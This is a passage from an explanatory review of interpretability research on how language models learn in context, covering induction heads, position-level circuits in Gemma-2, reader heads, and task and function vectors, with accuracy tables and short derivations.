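They then tested 34 tasks in which the model has to produce the answer itself, such as naming a capital. The Hapax model averaged 19.5% and the ordinary model 20.6%. In some of these tasks, the right answer can appear in another demonstration. When they excluded such prompts, the Hapax model scored 22.1% and the ordinary model 15.1%, so some of the ordinary model's success had come from copying. The ordinary model's sudden improvement between the 50th and the 500th token also disappeared when they counted only tokens that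 copying could not predict. The jump that Olsson and colleagues observed therefore seems to mark when the model learns to copy, and other in-context abilities can develop without copying.

Training did not remove induction entirely, since one of the Hapax model's 128 heads still reached a prefix-matching score above 80%, compared with 12 in the ordinary model. The accuracies were also low, and the main comparison used one training run per method. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) provides opposing evidence. Training data that strengthened induction heads also improved in-context learning, and the reverse held too. Both results can be true if induction heads help with many tasks but are not required for them.

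A high prefix-matching score does not show how much a model depends on a head. Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, added snippets of random tokens, each followed by an exact copy, to the training text of models with 130 million to a billion parameters. In the two smaller models, induction heads appeared in earlier layers than usual, but results on few-shot tasks hardly changed. At a billion parameters, the model trained only on natural text did best on a set of simple tasks such as capitalising a word or choosing an item from a list.

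Sabry and Belz then ablated the heads with the highest induction scores in each layer. In the billion-parameter models, this lowered the ordinary model's score on the simple tasks by 19.5% and that of the model trained on copies by 14.5%. Ablating random heads lowered the scores by 4.0% and 2.6%, respectively. They conclude that the extra training on copies created redundant heads, so the model depended less on any one of them. The results for the smallest model are harder to trust, because removing random heads improved the ordinary version's score by 17%.

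### Matching more than one token

Simple induction fails when the same token has been followed by different tokens earlier in the prompt. In *A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models*, Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025) built sequences by arranging chunks such as a b c, b c a and c b a in random order. The token c comes before a in one chunk and before b in another, so a head that attends equally to everything that has followed c cannot make the right prediction. Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters nevertheless learned to predict such sequences within the prompt.

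Some induction heads in later layers gradually shifted their attention to successors from the right kind of chunk, while those in earlier layers did not. The same difference appeared in ordinary sentences. One prompt mentioned San Antonio and its Alamo, then San Francisco and its bridge, then the Alamo again, and ended with "San". A later-layer induction head attended more to "Antonio" than to "Francisco", while an early-layer one attended to both about equally.

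The later heads depend on what Saanum and colleagues call *context-matching heads*, whose outputs encode whether the current chunk is the same as the one before. One of these, in layer 13 of the 1.5-billion-parameter model, always attends one token back, like a previous-token head. But by layer 13, the column it copies from already contains information about earlier tokens, so a chain of one-token steps can bring in a longer stretch of context. When the researchers ablated this head, an induction head in the next layer still attended mostly to tokens that had followed earlier occurrences of the current one, but it almost completely lost its preference for those in the right chunk. The ablated head had evidently supplied the wider context, while the identity of the previous token must have reached the induction head some other way.

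Attention can also match tokens by role instead of identity. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) tests rules such as ABA, in which the third item of every example repeats the first, whatever the tokens are. With one example, a model followed this rule 17% of the time. Replacing the outputs of three successive groups of attention heads with their outputs from a ten-example prompt raised this to 88%. Replacing only the outputs of the last group, which retrieves the answer, raised it to 67%, so the earlier groups also contributed.

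### Induction over whole texts

In the capitals prompt, "Japan" has not occurred before, so there is no earlier copy to match. Cho, Kato and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting In-Context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models*, proposed that models handle new inputs by comparing their meanings. They studied text classification, for instance prompts in which each film review ends with "Label:" and then "positive" or "negative". Their circuit has three steps:

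1. The colon before each label collects a representation of the review.
2. The label token takes in that representation from the colon, so that it holds both the label and the content of the review.
3. The final colon, which holds a representation of the query, attends to labels whose reviews were similar and copies those labels.

The last two steps correspond to the previous-token head and the induction head, with whole texts in place of tokens.

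Most of the evidence comes from Llama 3 70B with four demonstrations, averaged over six datasets. To test the encoding step, Cho and colleagues checked whether texts that were neighbours according to a separate text-encoding model also had neighbouring hidden states. Agreement was highest at the colon, and a simple classifier could predict the right label from the colon's hidden state. In later layers, the label token's hidden state came to resemble the colon's, while many heads attended from the label to the colon. These heads copied the text's representation whether the label was right or wrong. Later still, heads attended from the final colon to the labels, but more than half of these heads did not favour the correct label.

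Cho and colleagues tested whether the model relies on these steps by cutting the connections for each one in all layers of Llama 3 8B. With no connections cut, the model's accuracy was 68.6%.

| Connection cut | Accuracy lost (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Demonstration text to its colon | 30.6 |
| Query text to the final colon | 28.4 |
| Demonstration's colon to its label | 3.4 |
| Labels to the final colon | 10.2 |

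Cutting the same number of random connections lowered performance by at most 1.6 points, so every step plays some part. But cutting the second step, which the analogy with induction needs, lowered it by only 3.4 points. Information can still go directly from the review to the label token, so it may not have to pass through the colon. Cutting the connections from the labels to the final colon also lowered performance less than removing the demonstrations, which lowered it by 17.9 points. Some information must therefore reach the final colon in other ways, and Cho and colleagues describe several such bypasses.

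The largest loss is also difficult to interpret. When the colons in the demonstrations cannot attend to the demonstrations' texts, the model scores about 38%, well below the 50.7% it achieves with no demonstrations. Blocking this attention must therefore do more than hide the examples, perhaps because it leaves the model with unusual hidden states.

### Keeping only a few connections

These ablations show that the connections contribute, but not that they are enough. Bakalova and colleagues tested whether a small set of connections is enough by keeping only that set in Gemma-2 and corrupting all the others. They call each such set a *position-level circuit*, a graph whose nodes are positions in the prompt and whose arrows show which positions may send information to which others. To corrupt a connection, they patched in keys and values from a prompt of random words, as described earlier.

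Their prompts put a tab between input and output and a line break between demonstrations. In our example, the final tab takes the place of the final colon. The simplest circuit allows three kinds of arrow:

- from each input to its own output, such as Germany to Berlin
- from each output to the final tab
- from the query to the final tab

The model can then process each demonstration separately and combine the results at the end. Bakalova and colleagues call this the parallel circuit. The table shows its accuracy with ten demonstrations in the 2-billion-parameter Gemma-2, and how much that accuracy rose when they added links between demonstrations.

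| Task | Example | Full model | Parallel circuit | Final circuit | Links added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | mousse → mousse | 100% | 96% | 96% | none |
| Present-Past | give → gave | 99% | 93% | 94% | neighbouring inputs and neighbouring outputs |
| Person-Sport | Kasey Keller → soccer | 91% | 80% | 87% | neighbouring inputs and neighbouring outputs |
| Capitalization | mousse → Mousse | 99% | 55% | 97% | each output to all later outputs |
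| Country-Capital | Malaysia → Kuala Lumpur | 88% | 41% | 80% | neighbouring inputs and neighbouring outputs |

The parallel circuit keeps at least 85% of the full model's accuracy on the first three tasks, but less than 60% on Capitalization and Country-Capital. Going from three demonstrations to ten raises the share of capitals it gets right only from 40% to 41%. With the added links, every circuit reaches at least 90% of the full model's accuracy.

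The same circuits also passed the 90% mark in the versions with 9 and 27 billion parameters. For capitals, the links mattered less in the larger models. In the largest one, the parallel circuit alone reached 80% accuracy, compared with 89% for the full model. For Capitalization, the parallel circuit reached only 34% in that model, compared with 100% for the full model. A bigger model can apparently learn more from each demonstration separately for some tasks, but not all.

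### What passes along each connection

To find out what the arrows carry, Bakalova and colleagues used more selective replacements than random words. For example, they could replace Germany with another country, or with a word that isn't a country. If only the second change hurts performance, the arrow needs to carry the fact that the input is a country, but not which country.

The arrows from the outputs to the final tab carry information about the task. The model still names the right capital when these arrows bring information from entirely different countries and their capitals. If the pairs are mismatched, such as France with London, performance collapses in four of the five tasks. In the fifth, Person-Sport, the circuit keeps over 90% of the full accuracy even when the pairs are mismatched, as long as the inputs are athletes and the outputs are sports. This may help explain why in-context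 learning sometimes works even when many labels in the examples are wrong.

The links from inputs to their own outputs carry the inputs themselves, which the model needs to determine the relation within each pair. The links between demonstrations carry more general information. Those between neighbouring inputs indicate what kind of thing the inputs are. In Country-Capital, replacing the countries on these links with other countries did no harm, but replacing them with random words lowered accuracy. The random words affected both the demonstrations and the query. With three demonstrations, accuracy fell from 79% to 58% when the random words affected only the information passed from the query to the final tab, and to 70% when they affected only the information passed from the outputs.

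The links between outputs carry information about the kind of output and sometimes also about the task. On the Capitalization task with three demonstrations, the circuit's accuracy is normally 89%. It fell to 81% when the links carried information from other capitalised words, and to 56% when they carried information from random words. Many of the new errors were words copied from the prompt, which the model often does when it lacks information about the output.

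These results mean that the hidden state at "Athens" combines information about Greece and Athens with information from the preceding pair, which the model needs for full accuracy. Reordering or replacing demonstrations could therefore change what a later, unchanged demonstration contributes.

### When does attention choose between demonstrations?

In the linear attention model of von Oswald and colleagues, demonstrations are weighted by their similarity to the query, and the circuit of Cho and colleagues also selects similar texts. Bakalova and colleagues tested whether Gemma-2 selects demonstrations this way. On the attention connections from the outputs to the final tab, they replaced either the key or the query vectors with those from other valid prompts for the same task. This should have disrupted any selection by similarity, but accuracy changed by no more than 4 percentage points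 in any of the five tasks.

Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, found that keys matter when different demonstrations support different answers. They gave Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B sentences with arbitrary labels, such as "foo" for pleasant experiences and "bar" for unpleasant ones. They measured each model's preference, in nats, as the log-probability of the correct label minus that of the other label. A difference of 2 nats makes the correct label about seven times as likely as the other.

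About twenty heads in the middle layers write the class of each sentence into the hidden state of the label that follows it. In upper layers, about ninety *reader heads* then attend from the end of the query to the labels whose class matches the query's, and copy those labels. As in the sequence A B C A B, the key comes from information that an earlier head wrote into the label's hidden state, and the value comes from information that was already there.

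Gao and Gao changed the labels and the sentences separately. When they swapped "foo" and "bar" throughout the prompt, the values at the labels in nine upper layers of Qwen3-4B carried 86% of the effect. When they replaced one demonstration's sentence with one from the other class but kept its label, the preference for the correct answer fell by 2.87 nats, and the keys in the same layers carried 2.35 nats of that drop. Replacing the sentence with another from the same class changed the preference by only 0.08 nats.

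This result is compatible with the one from Gemma-2. In a list of capitals, every demonstration shows the same task, so it matters little which one receives the most attention. With "foo" and "bar", half the demonstrations support each label. An equal mixture would give the model no basis for choosing between the labels, so it has to select the relevant demonstrations.

A short formula describes much of this selection. Let $N$ be the number of demonstrations, $n$ the number whose class matches the query, and $L$ how much better a matching label scores than a non-matching one. The share of a reader head's attention that goes to matching labels is then

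$$m=\frac{n\,e^{L}}{n\,e^{L}+(N-n)+R}$$

where $R$ covers the rest of the prompt, including its first token, which receives whatever attention the head doesn't spend elsewhere. Gao and Gao fitted $L$ and $R$ for each head on prompts with twelve demonstrations. The formula then predicted the attention for prompts with one demonstration per class, with a median error of 0.07 in Qwen3-4B. With eighteen demonstrations the error was 0.15, because the heads hardly increased their total attention to matching labels when there were more of them. A formula fitted to one prompt length can therefore fail at another.

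The reader heads also depend on whether any label has occurred twice. Heads in early layers detect this repetition, and later heads carry the signal to the end of the query. Without it, the reader heads attend mostly to the first token and retrieve little. The models found the right label about 20% of the time with one demonstration per class and 96% of the time with six. The reader heads can retrieve even a label that occurs only once if other labels repeat, so changing one demonstration can affect how the model uses all the others.

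### Demonstrations that fit two tasks

Some English verbs, such as "put" and "spread", have the same present and past forms, so a demonstration with such a verb fits both the Present-Past and Copying tasks. Bakalova and colleagues used these verbs in seven of ten demonstrations, so only the other three identified the right task. The full model still answered correctly 95% of the time, but the parallel circuit's accuracy fell from 93% on ordinary prompts to 56%, mostly because it copied the query. Adding links between neighbouring inputs and outputs raised its accuracy to 68%. To reach 90%, the circuit also needed links through the tabs, which had contributed little on ordinary prompts.

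The links could help in two ways. The ambiguous demonstrations might take on the past-tense task from the clear ones, or the clear ones might change so that they outweigh the ambiguous majority. To find out which was true, the researchers replaced what one group of outputs sent to the final tab:

| Outputs changed | Source of the replacement | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 90% |
| Ambiguous | Prompt with only ambiguous verbs | 90% |
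| Ambiguous | Prompt with only clear verbs | 94% |
| Clear | Prompt with only ambiguous verbs | 2% |
| Clear | Prompt with only clear verbs | 46% |

Changing the ambiguous demonstrations made little difference, so the model does not depend on reinterpreting them. In the last row, the replacements also came from clear past-tense examples, but ones that had never had ambiguous examples around them. These replacements cut the accuracy by half, so the clear demonstrations must change in response to the ambiguous ones.

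The experiment replaced keys and values together, so it does not show whether the clear demonstrations attract more attention or send a stronger signal. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, a follow-up by the same group (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), examined the two separately. The task information that the model builds from several demonstrations was close to a weighted sum of contributions from each one, and attention shifted towards the more informative and less ambiguous ones. These shifts in attention improved the task information more consistently than changes in the values did, especially in ambiguous prompts. Attention between demonstrations can thus determine how much weight each one gets later, even when the final combination is a simple sum.

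### What a graph of positions leaves out

The circuits describe differences between a real prompt and a corrupted one. Bakalova and colleagues' random-word prompts kept the tabs, the line breaks and the number of tokens in each word, so the "cut" connections still carried anything the model inferred from the format alone. Their conclusion that most separators play no important role in ordinary prompts therefore means that the separators don't need to carry information about the particular words. The model may still need them to recognise where one demonstration ends and the next begins.

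This may partly explain the disagreement with Cho and colleagues, whose circuit passes through the colon before each label. They blocked connections completely, which also removed information about the format, and their template contained the word "Label" instead of a tab. Bakalova and colleagues therefore do not claim that the earlier circuit is wrong for its own prompts. The separators also matter more when the prompt contains few examples. With a single country-capital pair, removing the connections through the separators before the final tab lowered accuracy from 80% to 62%.

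More than one circuit can be good enough. For Country-Capital, Bakalova and colleagues could add links from each input to later inputs or from each output to later inputs. With ten demonstrations, accuracy was 81% with the first option and 82% with the second. They preferred the first because it allowed fewer routes and was easier to interpret. With only 100 test prompts per task, a one-point difference is too small to be meaningful, so we can't use the accuracies to determine which set of links the intact model relies on more.

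Researchers also have to work out circuits like these separately for each task. Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for a more general rule in *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels*. They measured how strongly each of 800 words influenced a model's answers to a fixed set of questions, and how much the word's hidden state varied between sentences. Words with less influence, such as pronouns, tended to absorb more from their context. But the effect also depended on the pair of words. For example, a man's name changed the hidden state of "he" more than that of "she". The properties of single words may therefore predict which way information moves on average, but not which connection a particular prompt requires.

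Position-level graphs also merge all layers. An arrow from "Athens" to the final tab covers every head in the model, so the graph does not show in which layers the information moves. Information can travel from "Germany" through "Greece" and "Athens" to the final tab only if each step happens in a higher layer than the one before. Bakalova and colleagues recovered some of this order by estimating the importance of individual heads and removing the least important ones. Links between demonstrations were mostly in the lower half of the model, and links to the final tab were mostly in the middle and upper layers, where they often involved the heads that carry task information. But the researchers allowed accuracy to drop by up to a tenth at each stage of this pruning, so the more detailed circuits are less complete.

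The layer at which information moves can matter as much as the positions it moves between. When Gao and Gao changed the class of one demonstration in Llama-3.2-3B, the log-probability of the correct answer fell by 0.23 nats. Patching the keys and values at the labels in layers 7 to 13 reproduced 0.15 nats of this drop, and so did patching them in layers 14 to 20. The layers below and above these accounted for at most 0.04 nats each, because in the lower layers the class had not yet reached the label, and in the upper layers the model had already read it. A graph that shows only which positions pass information to which would have the same arrow in all these cases. It would also leave out the feed-forward layers, where Merullo and colleagues located a key step in naming capital cities.

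## How much of a prompt fits in one vector

In the position-level circuits for Gemma-2, task information moves from the outputs of the demonstrations to the last position of the prompt. If a single hidden state there can hold all of it, copying that state into a prompt without demonstrations should make the model do the task. Two research groups tried this in 2023, and it often worked.

### Moving a task to another prompt

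Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, call such a vector a *task vector*. For the capitals task, their method works like this:

1. Run the model on "Germany → Berlin, Greece → Athens, Peru →", where Peru is a dummy query.
2. Save the hidden state of the last arrow after layer $L$.
3. Run the model on the real query alone, "Japan →", and overwrite the arrow's hidden state after layer $L$ with the saved vector.
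4. Let the remaining layers run and read the answer.

The saved vector contains nothing about Japan, because Japan was not in the first prompt. The second prompt has no demonstrations, so the later layers cannot look anything up in them. If the model answers "Tokyo" with the vector and did not do so without it, it must have combined the task from the vector with the country from the hidden state at "Japan".

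In principle, a model's answer $T(S,x)$ could depend on the demonstrations $S$ and the query $x$ in any way at all. The experiment tests whether it has a simpler form,

$$T(S,x)\approx f(x;\theta(S))$$

where $\theta(S)$ is the task vector and $f$ is a run of the model in which $S$ has no other influence.

Hendel and colleagues tested 18 simple tasks on seven models with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters, choosing the layer $L$ by trial on separate examples. With the vector, the models kept about 80 to 90% of their normal few-shot accuracy. With neither the vector nor demonstrations, they reached 10 to 20%. The best layer was in the middle of the network.

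The vector can even override demonstrations that are still in the prompt. When the demonstrations showed how to pick the last item of a list, LLaMA did so 95% of the time. Inserting a vector for picking the first item made it pick that item 78% of the time.

If this worked perfectly for every task, each list of demonstrations would correspond to one vector in the space of hidden states at layer $L$. Two lists with the same vector would have the same effect on every query, and we could predict the model's answers without tracing how it computed the vector. The layout of the vectors supports this picture. Hendel and colleagues made 50 vectors for each task from different demonstrations and dummy queries. Vectors for the same task formed a cluster, and those for related tasks lay near each other.

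However, all the tasks had one-token answers, and the researchers left open whether a single vector would be enough for harder ones. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) proposes a stricter definition, under which a model has formed a task vector only if inserting the vector gives accuracy close to that of ordinary in-context learning and higher than that of the bare query. Whether a vector can replace the demonstrations is then a separate question for each model and task.

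### Building the vector from attention heads

A hidden state in the middle of the network contains much more than the task. To isolate the part that carries the task, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, first averaged the last token's hidden state over many prompts that asked for antonyms. When they added this average at layer 12 of GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, the model produced the right antonym for a query with no examples 24.3% of the time.

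They then looked for the attention heads responsible. For each head $a$, they computed its average output $\bar a$ over normal prompts for the task. Next, they shuffled the outputs among the demonstrations, so that Germany might be paired with Athens, and measured how much the average output helped the model recover:

$$\text{score}(a)=P(\text{correct}\mid \text{shuffled prompt},\ a:=\bar a)-P(\text{correct}\mid \text{shuffled prompt})$$

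A *function vector* is a task vector built from selected heads. In GPT-J, these are the ten heads, out of 448, with the highest scores across all tasks. The function vector for one task is the sum of their average outputs on that task. The heads attend mainly to the outputs of the demonstrations, which are also the source of the task information in the Gemma-2 circuits.

Todd and colleagues added the function vector to the last token's hidden state about a third of the way up the network. The table gives the average accuracy over six tasks, including capitals, antonyms and French translation.

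| Model | Prompt | Without the vector | With the vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | Shuffled demonstrations | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| GPT-J | Query only | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| Llama 2 70B | Shuffled demonstrations | 52.3% | 96.5% |
| Llama 2 70B | Query only | 8.2% | 83.8% |

These figures include only queries the model answers correctly with ten proper demonstrations, so 57.5% means the vector recovers a little over half of what the full prompt achieves. The results are much better with shuffled demonstrations, probably because these still show the prompt's format and what kind of word should come next. The function vector alone does not fully replace that information.

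The vector also works in ordinary sentences. GPT-J continued 'The word "x", means' with the antonym of x 1.5% of the time without the vector and 55.2% of the time with it.

*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) finds the right heads without patching each one in turn. It selects the heads whose outputs on a task deviate most from their average behaviour, and builds the vector from these deviations. Seven to ten of the top ten heads stayed the same when the prompts changed.

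### Function-vector heads or induction heads?

These results raise the question of whether few-shot learning depends on function-vector heads or on the induction heads that Olsson and colleagues had proposed. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared the two kinds of head in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Every head received two scores. The *induction score*, like the prefix-matching score, measures how much a head attends to the token that followed an earlier copy of the current token. The *function-vector score*, taken from Todd and colleagues, measures how much a head helps the model recover the correct answer when the demonstrations are shuffled.

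They defined induction heads as the top 2% of heads by induction score, and function-vector heads as the top 2% by function-vector score. In seven of the models, no head belonged to both groups, and in the others the overlap was 5 to 15%. But in most models, a function-vector head had a higher induction score than about 90 to 95% of all heads, and induction heads ranked similarly high on the function-vector score.

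This relation makes ordinary ablation misleading, because removing many heads with high induction scores also removes some function-vector heads. Yin and Steinhardt therefore used *ablation with exclusion*. When they removed heads with high induction scores, they kept the top 2% of function-vector heads, and vice versa. They replaced the removed heads' outputs with averages and measured accuracy with ten demonstrations on 19 tasks they had not used to score the heads.

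In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads in this way lowered accuracy about as much as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads still lowered it considerably. Removing either kind of head had similar effects in the smallest model, and the difference between them grew with model size.

The older evidence for induction heads came from measuring how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th, which Yin and Steinhardt call the *token-loss difference*. Copying from earlier in the text can produce this improvement. Few-shot accuracy instead measures whether the model answers a new query correctly, and the correct answer often appears nowhere in the prompt. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads affected the token-loss difference more than removing function-vector heads did, although the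 gap shrank as models grew. Induction heads can therefore matter for predicting ordinary text even if few-shot accuracy barely depends on them.

Sabry and Belz did not exclude function-vector heads when they removed the strongest induction heads, so losing some function-vector heads may have caused part of the drop in accuracy.

The comparison somewhat favors heads with high function-vector scores, though. That score measures a head's effect on few-shot answers, whereas the induction score measures where a head attends in random text. Heads selected for their effect on some few-shot tasks are likely to matter for others too, so testing on separate tasks reduces this advantage but does not remove it. The experiment still shows that a head can have a high induction score and contribute little to few-shot accuracy.

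Yin and Steinhardt found that many function-vector heads started as induction heads during training and later lost much of that behaviour, while the reverse never happened. They speculate that induction makes the more complex mechanism easier to learn. If so, little induction may be needed, since Şahin and colleagues' Hapax model nearly matched the ordinary model on few-shot tasks despite having only one strong induction head.

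The ablations show that the model needs certain heads, which build the vector by collecting information from many positions, so these results do not show that a single vector is sufficient.

### A task vector as one blended demonstration

In *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) conjecture that an inserted task vector acts like a single demonstration that blends all the original ones (their *linear combination conjecture*).

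The idea comes from the linear-attention models that implement gradient descent. Suppose now that each output $y_i$ is a vector and that the hidden rule is a matrix $W$, so that $y_i=Wx_i$. Dong and colleagues gave the input, the arrow and the output separate tokens, with the arrows empty at first. In the solution they derived, the first layer joins each input to its output and also writes a weighted sum of the demonstrations onto each arrow:

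$$\tilde x=\sum_i\beta_i x_i,\qquad \tilde y=\sum_i\beta_i y_i$$

This sum has the same form as a demonstration, with an input part $\tilde x$ and an output part $\tilde y$. When only this sum is inserted into a prompt, the next layer processes it as a demonstration.

To see what this loses, compare the two estimates of $W$ after one gradient step. With all the demonstrations, the estimate is

$$\hat W_{\text{all}}=\eta\sum_i y_i x_i^{\top}$$

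With only the blend, it is

$$\hat W_{\text{blend}}=\eta\,\tilde y\,\tilde x^{\top}=\eta\sum_i\sum_j\beta_i\beta_j\,y_i x_j^{\top}$$

The blend links every input to every output, including the wrong ones. Its prediction for a query $x_q$ is $\eta\,\tilde y\,(\tilde x\cdot x_q)$, so the query can change only the size and sign of a prediction along $\tilde y$. A matrix like this, whose outputs all lie along one direction, has *rank one*.

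One example is a task that swaps two vectors, with the demonstrations $(1,0)\to(0,1)$ and $(0,1)\to(1,0)$. With a step size of 1, the full set of demonstrations gives the right answer for both inputs. If both demonstrations have a weight of 1, their blend is $(1,1)\to(1,1)$. The queries $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ then both produce $(1,1)$, an equal mixture of the right answer and the wrong one.

No choice of weights fixes this. Suppose a rank-one matrix $\hat W=ab^{\top}$ turns $x$ into $y$ and $y$ back into $x$, and that neither vector is zero. Then $y=a\,(b\cdot x)$ and $x=a\,(b\cdot y)$, so both are multiples of $a$, and $x=cy$ for some number $c$. Applying the matrix gives

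$$y=\hat Wx=c\,\hat Wy=cx=c^2y$$

so $c$ is 1 or $-1$. The matrix can map a vector to itself or to its opposite and back, but it cannot swap two vectors in any other case.

Dong and colleagues found signs of a similar process in language models. They measured how strongly each attention connection affected the prediction and found that the last arrow drew on all the demonstrations' outputs at layer 12, just below the best layer for inserting a task vector. When they altered one demonstration at a time, altering a later one changed the vector more, as a version of their theory predicts. This also fits Wang and colleagues' finding that the task information from several demonstrations is close to a weighted sum.

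### Tasks that run in both directions

To test the limit, Dong and colleagues combined simple tasks with their inverses. In the two-way capital-letter task, for example, the prompt is "a → A, B → b, c → C, D →" and the correct answer is "d". They used Llama-7B with ten demonstrations. In the table, "ICL" means ordinary in-context learning, and the one-way columns show the direction in the example.

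| Task | Example | One way, ICL | One way, vector | Two ways, ICL | Two ways, vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter case | a → A | 1.00 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| Gerund | go → going | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.41 |
| Plural | dog → dogs | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Past tense | go → went | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.52 | 0.33 |
| English–French | hello → bonjour | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.54 | 0.35 |
| Antonyms | happy → sad | – | – | 0.83 | 0.73 |
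| Copying | A → A | – | – | 1.00 | 0.98 |

Letter case is the clearest test, because the model makes no mistakes in either version with ordinary in-context learning. With the task vector, the model still outputs the right letter, but its case is almost random. The past tense and French are weaker tests, since the model performs poorly on the two-way versions even when it has all the demonstrations.

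Dong and colleagues use their proof to explain the two exceptions. Copying corresponds to $x=y$, and antonyms correspond to $x=-y$ if opposite meanings have opposite vectors. But the proof covers only a single pair. A rank-one matrix could not copy the whole alphabet or turn 26 different small letters into 26 different capitals, because all its outputs lie along one line. Llama-7B does both with a task vector. Taken literally, the theory therefore predicts too many failures, and the language model must be doing something the linear model leaves out.

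One likely difference is that the transformer adds updates to vectors that already contain information about the query. This also weakens the proof. If capital and small letters differed only in the sign of one coordinate, a rank-one update that subtracts twice that coordinate would turn each into the other. A real transformer could therefore swap two sets of words with such an update. Experiments show that it fails to do so with a task vector, but this failure is not mathematically necessary.

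The conjecture still gives a good reason for the failure. One demonstration of a two-way task shows only one direction, and a blend of "a → A" and "B → b" doesn't show when to use each direction. Separate demonstrations keep this information. In Llama-13B, a task vector without demonstrations gave 50.7% accuracy on the two-way tasks. Adding four ordinary demonstrations raised this to 70.4%, compared with 67.2% for the demonstrations alone. Inserting a different vector at every arrow raised it only slightly more, to 72.5%.

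### When the effect depends on the query

A function vector adds the same thing to the hidden state whatever the query is. Kwon, Choi and Sohn (2026), in *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, measured how much this costs in text classification. They ran LLaMA-3.1-8B on each query with and without demonstrations and took the difference between the final hidden states of the last token:

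$$\Delta(x)=h_{\text{with}}(x)-h_{\text{without}}(x)$$

Adding the exact difference to $h_{\text{without}}(x)$ would reproduce in-context learning perfectly. Kwon and colleagues tested how well three simple formulas predict this difference for new queries. They fitted the formulas on 256 queries without using the queries' labels. The formulas were a constant vector $c$ equal to the average of the differences, a linear map $W h_{\text{without}}(x)$, and a small two-layer neural network. The table compares them with other methods on eight classification benchmarks.

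| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Constant vector at the final layer | 55.72% |
| No demonstrations | 63.48% |
| Function vector | 66.75% |
| Hendel and colleagues' task vector | 70.75% |
| Linear map at the final layer | 75.21% |
| Two-layer network at the final layer | 77.74% |
| In-context learning with up to 30 demonstrations | 82.66% |

The constant vector did worse than no demonstrations at all. This is less surprising than it looks, because only the unembedding comes after the final layer. The score of a label $w$ becomes

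$$u_w\cdot(h+c)=u_w\cdot h+u_w\cdot c$$

so the constant gives each label the same bonus or penalty for every query. It can correct a general preference for "positive" over "negative", but it cannot help the model tell a good review from a bad one.

The 19-point gap between the constant vector and the linear map shows that, by the final layer, the effect of the demonstrations differs a great deal from one query to another. Fixed vectors can still be useful. Hendel and colleagues' task vector also ignores the real query, yet it did 15 points better than the constant vector because several layers could still combine it with the query.

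The linear map is also a fixed description of the task, since the same $W$ is used for every query. A static account could therefore treat a task as a linear map instead of a single vector. But a hidden state in this model has 4,096 entries, while $W$ has almost 17 million, and a fit to 256 queries can give it a rank of up to 256. Fitting $W$ also takes 256 runs with the full prompt, and using it is still more than 7 points less accurate than using the demonstrations.

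Accuracy alone can hide differences between methods, so Kwon and colleagues also compared the probabilities each method gave to the labels with those from in-context learning. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical, was 0.694 for the constant vector, 0.147 for the linear map and 0.132 for the small network. The linear map therefore comes much closer than the constant vector to the model's normal predictions, as well as to the right answers.

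Xiong, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators*, explain one reason why adding a vector is not enough. An attention head's weights sum to one, so any attention that goes to the demonstrations is no longer available for the query. Let $m'$ be the mixture that a head would collect if it could not attend to the demonstrations, and let $w$ be the share of attention that it gives to the rest of the prompt. The mixture it really collects is exactly

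$$m=w\,m'+b,\qquad b=\sum_{i\in\text{demonstrations}}a_i v_i$$

If 60% of a head's attention goes to the demonstrations, the head's usual contribution shrinks to 40% of its size, and the head also adds $b$. A fixed vector can supply something like $b$, but it can't shrink a contribution that varies with the query.

Both $w$ and $b$ vary with the query, but Xiong and colleagues found them stable enough within a task to average over a set of examples. They applied the averages throughout the network when the model received only the query. Across four models and eight tasks, this worked better overall than methods that insert fixed vectors. Ordinary task vectors recovered much of the benefit of the demonstrations on simple tasks such as capitalising words, but did worse on tasks that required several steps of reasoning about the query.

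### A rule that works for any words

In the capitals task, a vector can refer to a relation that the model learned in training. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied rules that apply to randomly chosen words, so the model cannot use what it knows about them. An example is:

> cat dog cat, sun key sun, pen map

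This follows the rule ABA, so the next word is "pen". Under the rule ABB, each example would repeat its second word, and the answer would be "map". With two complete examples, Llama 3 70B gets 95% of these prompts right. The researchers found three groups of attention heads that do the work in turn:

1. *Symbol abstraction heads* in early layers operate at the third word of each example. They attend to the earlier word that it repeats and mostly copy that word's place in the example, not its identity. At the second "cat", they write something like "same as the first word".
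2. *Symbolic induction heads* in middle layers operate at the end of the prompt. They attend to the third words of the examples and predict which role comes next, here "the first word".
3. *Retrieval heads* in later layers use this role to find the right word in the query and copy it.

Yang and colleagues showed that the middle heads carry a role instead of a word by using pairs of prompts with the same answer. The answer is "pen" in both "cat dog cat, pen map" and "dog cat cat, map pen", but it is the first word after the comma in the first prompt and the second in the other. They patched heads from the second prompt into the first. The patch should change nothing if a head carries the word "pen", but should move the answer towards "map" if the head carries the role "second word". Patching the symbolic induction heads moved the answer towards "map".

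As the researchers ablated more heads from any of the three groups, the probability of the correct answer quickly fell to zero. In a control that ablated less relevant heads from the same layers, they had to ablate almost all heads in the model to reach zero.

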